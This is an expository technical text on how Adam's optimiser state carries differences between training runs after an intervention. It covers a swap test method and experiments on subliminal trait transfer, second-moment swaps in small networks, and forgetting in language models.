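When an early intervention ends, the altered run can differ from its control in its optimiser state as well as its weights. A difference in the optimiser state can't affect the model's answers at that moment, because the answers depend only on the weights. But it does affect the next training steps, which turn it into a difference in the weights.

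Gradient descent with momentum keeps one running total of past gradients. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\mu$ for the decay rate, the update is

$$m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta m_t$$

Adam keeps two averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}$$

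The first moment, $m$, averages the gradients and largely sets the direction of the step. The second moment, $v$, averages their squares. Adam divides by the square root of $v$, which gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients have been large. Both averages start at zero, and the factors containing $\beta_1^t$ and $\beta_2^t$ correct for this. These factors depend on the step count, $t$, so Adam has to store that too. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

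### How long an early gradient lasts

Each new step multiplies an old gradient's contribution by the decay rate, commonly 0.9 for the first moment and 0.999 for the second.

| Steps since the gradient | Share left in the first moment | Share left in the second moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 500 | Practically none | 61% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 37% |

In the silenced-head experiment, 1,000 steps of ordinary training therefore remove the intervention's gradients from the first moment but leave more than a third of their contribution to the second moment.

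The averages of two runs can stay different for longer than this, because different weights produce different gradients, which feed new differences into the averages. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, proved that in exact arithmetic, two Adam runs with any difference in their weights or moments never become identical, even on the same batches. The difference may still become too small to matter.

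The silenced head shows how an intervention can keep affecting training after it ends. During the first 100 steps, the head's own weights receive zero gradients, so both of Adam's moments stay at zero while the step count rises to 100. Suppose that each weight's gradient is constant after release. The first moment recovers within a few dozen steps, but the second takes much longer, so Adam divides by too small a number. Updates to the head's weights peak at 2.1 times their normal size about 14 steps after release, and are still 1.4 times normal at 100 steps after release.

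Real gradients are noisy, so the size of this burst would vary. Whether the burst occurs also depends on the software. PyTorch's Adam skips weights that have no gradient at all and doesn't advance their step count. Freezing the head's weights from the start would therefore not cause the burst, although multiplying its output by zero would.

### The swap test

To find out where a difference lies, the experimenter can take both runs at release and pair each set of weights with three optimiser states: its own, the other run's and a fresh one. All six combinations then train on identical batches. Let $Y_{AC}$ be the later score of the altered run's weights with the control's optimiser state, and name the other combinations in the same way. The contributions of the weights and the optimiser state are

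$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{AA} - Y_{CA}) + (Y_{AC} - Y_{CC})\right]$$

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{AA} - Y_{AC}) + (Y_{CA} - Y_{CC})\right]$$

and they add up to the full difference, $Y_{AA} - Y_{CC}$. Swapping the two moments separately shows which one matters. The test needs runs that share a starting checkpoint, as branched runs do, because a stored average is only useful to a weight that does the same job in both models.

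Replacing the optimiser state changes both the length and the direction of the next step. If the experimenter clears only the first moment and the gradients are steady, the next step is a tenth of its usual length. A full reset usually lengthens the next step, which moves almost every weight by the full learning rate. Ordinary steps are shorter because noisy gradients partly cancel in the first moment.

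To compare directions alone, the experimenter can rescale the new step. If $\delta$ is the step with the original state and $q$ is the step with the replacement, the rescaled step is

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert q\rVert}\,q$$

Step lengths can be matched across the whole model or in each layer separately. This matches only the first step, and later steps can differ in length. Matching every step is stricter but changes how the optimiser works, so it makes sense to report the unmatched result too.

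### Transplanting the first moment

Xu studied subliminal trait transfer, where a student model picks up a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it. One teacher preferred owls and another was neutral, and both wrote completions made only of numbers. Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B shared 40 updates. One copy then trained for four updates on the owl teacher's numbers, and the other trained for four on the neutral teacher's. Both then had four identical updates without the owl teacher's data. The training used LoRA and AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay.

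Just before the last four updates, Xu copied the owl run's weights, first moment and second moment into the neutral run in every combination. Copying only the first moment did not immediately change the neutral model's weights, activations or outputs, but differences appeared and grew as training continued. In a version with Llama-3.2-1B, the difference in the weights rose from 0.061 after one update to 0.196 after four, and the difference in the activations rose from 3.7 to 9.8.

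In Qwen, the weights and first moment together reproduced the final difference between the runs almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.5% of the total. Neither was enough alone, and the second moment alone had almost no effect. Xu also tested teachers with other preferences. With a teacher that preferred oaks, the full difference in state raised the student's preference score by 0.0152, and the first moment alone raised it by 0.0061, or 40% of that.

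These behavioural effects were tiny. The score is a difference in log-likelihood, so a score of 0.0152 means the favoured answer was only about 1.5% more likely relative to the alternative. The average effect was close to zero for cats and in the wrong direction for the colour red. The transplants are good evidence that the first moment can carry a difference into later training, but not that it reliably carries a preference.

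The effect also depended on the further training. In a longer experiment, with eight updates on the teachers' data, Xu put the same pairs of Qwen models through three kinds of further training, designed to interact with the stored difference in contrasting ways. After eight more updates, the owl data had changed the preference score by an average of −0.658, +0.008 or +0.658, depending on the kind of training. In Llama, the gaps between the three outcomes roughly doubled when Xu extended the further training to sixteen updates, but the model's generated text showed no change beyond noise. These runs also kept the differences in their weights, so the optimiser was not responsible for the whole effect. Sixteen updates is also well within the period when the first moment still holds some of the early gradients.

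*Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) also found that the first moment contributed to a delayed response to earlier data, accounting for about 21% of it in transformers with 0.3 million and 1 million weights. Lowering $\beta_1$ cut this contribution to 42% of its original size.

### Swapping second moments between matched networks

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) tested whether optimiser history could make two equally accurate networks learn differently. Each network had 308 weights and compressed two noisy signals into two numbers, from which it reconstructed both signals. The reference network always received the first signal with less noise than the second. For the other network, the first signal was clearer in half the batches and the second in the other half, in random order, but the training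 loss gave 80% of the weight to errors on the first signal. After 500 updates, the two networks matched on five measures of accuracy, within margins set in advance.

Both networks then received ten identical updates that favoured the second signal. The table shows how far their relative accuracy shifted towards that signal, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over 40 seeds.

| Optimiser state at the start | Reference network | Alternating network | Gap |
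|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.362 | 0.165 | 0.197 |
| Own, with the other's first moment | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.198 |
| Own, with the other's second moment | 0.195 | 0.322 | −0.127 |
| Fresh | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.010 |

Swapping the first moments made almost no difference, while swapping the second moments reversed the gap. The swap test formulas, applied to these averages, give the second moment's share as 0.162 of the original gap of 0.197, or 82%.

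Most of this was due to step length. The reference network's second moments were smaller, so its average step multiplier was almost twice the other network's. The researchers traced the smaller second moments to the gradients for the two signals, which largely cancelled in the reference network's first layer. In another group of 40 seeds, where the gap was 0.191, matching the average multiplier at the start reduced it to 0.088, and matching the length of every step reduced it to 0.030. Swapping the second moments while keeping the step lengths matched reduced it to 0.007, so the direction of the steps also had a small effect.

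The gap was largest after 10 to 20 updates and had practically disappeared by update 500, when the second moment would still hold about 61% of its starting contents. The gap closed because the slower network caught up, not because the optimiser had lost its record of the past. The lifetime of an average is therefore a poor guide to how long it will affect behaviour.

With a fresh optimiser, the weights of the two networks still carried a difference, but it took longer to show. Ten updates after a reset, the gap was only 0.010, which alone would suggest that the weights were equivalent for this purpose. By update 50 it had grown to 0.027, and with plain gradient descent it reached 0.043. It also faded by update 500.

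The relative effects of the weights and the optimiser state depended on the settings. When $\beta_2$ was 0.9 and the initial training lasted 1,500 updates, resetting the optimiser increased the ten-update gap from 0.076 to 0.107, so the inherited optimiser state had been offsetting part of the difference due to the weights. These networks were very small and trained on artificial signals. In a test with real room-sensor data, the researchers could not match the networks' starting accuracy, but changing the second moments still affected later learning.

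### Older gradients and lost answers

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) studied what Adam's first moment does while a language model learns a second task. They trained Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B for 600 updates to classify text by sentiment, then for 128 updates to classify news by topic. Adam's averages carried over to the second task.

They split the loss on the old task into two parts. If $y$ is the correct answer and $S$ is the set of possible answers to the old task, then

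$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(y \mid S) - \log p(S)$$

The first part, confusion, rises when the model mixes up the old answers. The second, leakage, rises when probability moves from those answers to other words. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. When the new task used different answer words, Pythia ended with 0% accuracy on the old task. If it had to choose between the two old answers, though, it was still right 63% to 81% of the time.

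Each Adam step also splits into two parts, one from the stored first moment and one from the current gradient:

$$\delta_t \approx -P_t\beta_1 m_{t-1} - P_t(1-\beta_1)g_t$$

where $P_t$ combines the learning rate, the bias correction and the scaling by the second moment. Ruscio and colleagues multiplied each part by the gradient of the leakage to estimate its effect, and added up the results over training. In all 13 runs that they analysed this way, the stored part increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it. The table breaks this down for one Pythia run, in nats, the units of a loss based on natural logarithms.

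| Source of the update | Estimated effect on leakage |
|---|---|
| First moment left from the sentiment task | +0.02 |
| News gradients 1 to 4 updates old | −0.65 |
| News gradients 5 to 16 updates old | +3.38 |
| News gradients at least 17 updates old | +1.84 |
| Current gradient | −0.68 |

The harmful gradients were "old" only on the timescale of the first moment. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient keeps 17% of its weight after 17 updates and hardly any after 50. Nearly all the harm in this run came from gradients on the new task, so clearing the first moment between the two tasks would have prevented very little harm. The estimates show which gradients pointed towards leakage, but not whether the age of those gradients caused the harm.

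Ruscio and colleagues therefore cleared the first moment at updates 8, 32 and 64 of the news task, matched the size of the first new step layer by layer or in similar blocks, and trained for 32 more updates. Compared with keeping the first moment, clearing it lowered the final loss on the old task by an average of 0.127 nats in Pythia and 0.267 in SmolLM2, and the average was lower for all three seeds of each model. The immediate effect was less consistent. In one SmolLM2 run, clearing the first moment at update 8 turned a rise of 0.080 nats into a fall of 0.036, but in another, keeping it worked better.

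The lasting benefit of clearing the first moment may come largely from slower learning. When the researchers compared Pythia runs at the same loss on the news task, clearing the first moment made the old-task loss 0.004 nats higher at one news-task loss level and 0.026 lower at another. The researchers matched only the length of the first step, and a cleared first moment takes time to build up again. If the gradients were steady, the later steps would lose the equivalent of about 8 of the 32 updates. Comparing runs at equal progress on the new task is therefore as important as matching the first step.

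### What a reset at release can establish

Suppose the experimenter resets the optimiser in both the altered run and its control when the silenced head is turned back on. If the runs still differ by more than the noise floor after 1,000 steps, the weights at the reset were enough to preserve the mark. The optimiser may still have helped create the mark, because a reset doesn't undo the earlier effect of the optimiser's averages on the weights.

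If the difference disappears after the reset, the optimiser state was probably necessary for it under those conditions. The two sets of weights may still differ, however. In Takahashi and colleagues' networks, a test ten updates after the reset would have missed the difference that appeared by update 50.

A reset also changes how the control trains. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) edited a transformer's weights without changing its outputs, then continued training for 2,500 steps. With the optimiser reset, the edited model ended 0.277 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) worse than its control. When the researchers kept the optimiser's moments and transformed them to fit the edited weights, the gap was 0.058. The control also did better with a reset than without one. But the reset runs had a new learning-rate schedule with a warm-up, while the others continued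 the old schedule, so resetting the moments may not fully explain these differences.

In some cases the weights clearly carry the mark. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on modular (clock-face) arithmetic. Partway through training, Truong treated each network's weights as one long vector and combined the length of one network's vector with the direction of another's. In all 40 combinations, the resulting network eventually used the frequency pattern of the run that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect. The result held whether Truong reset Adam's moments or transplanted them between the runs. These networks had not yet reached a general solution, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning a model that already works well.

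### What to report

For someone else to repeat a swap test, the report needs to give:

- the exact optimiser, its decay rates, $\epsilon$, weight decay and learning-rate schedule;
- what each reset cleared, listing the first moment, second moment, step count and schedule separately;
- whether the experimenter matched step lengths, for which steps, and over the whole model or layer by layer;
- the batch order and random seeds, and whether two unchanged copies finish identically;
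- the results for all six combinations at several times after release, including progress on the new task.

Publishing the optimiser state at release also helps. *LLMTailor* (2026) estimates that a full training checkpoint takes at least seven times as much storage as the 16-bit model alone, because it holds both moments and a more precise copy of the weights. A model-only checkpoint is enough to test the model's answers or continue training with a fresh optimiser, but not to run the swap. Takahashi and colleagues released their code, checkpoints and records, and when they repeated 160 of the initial training runs in the same software environment, every final state matched the saved one exactly.
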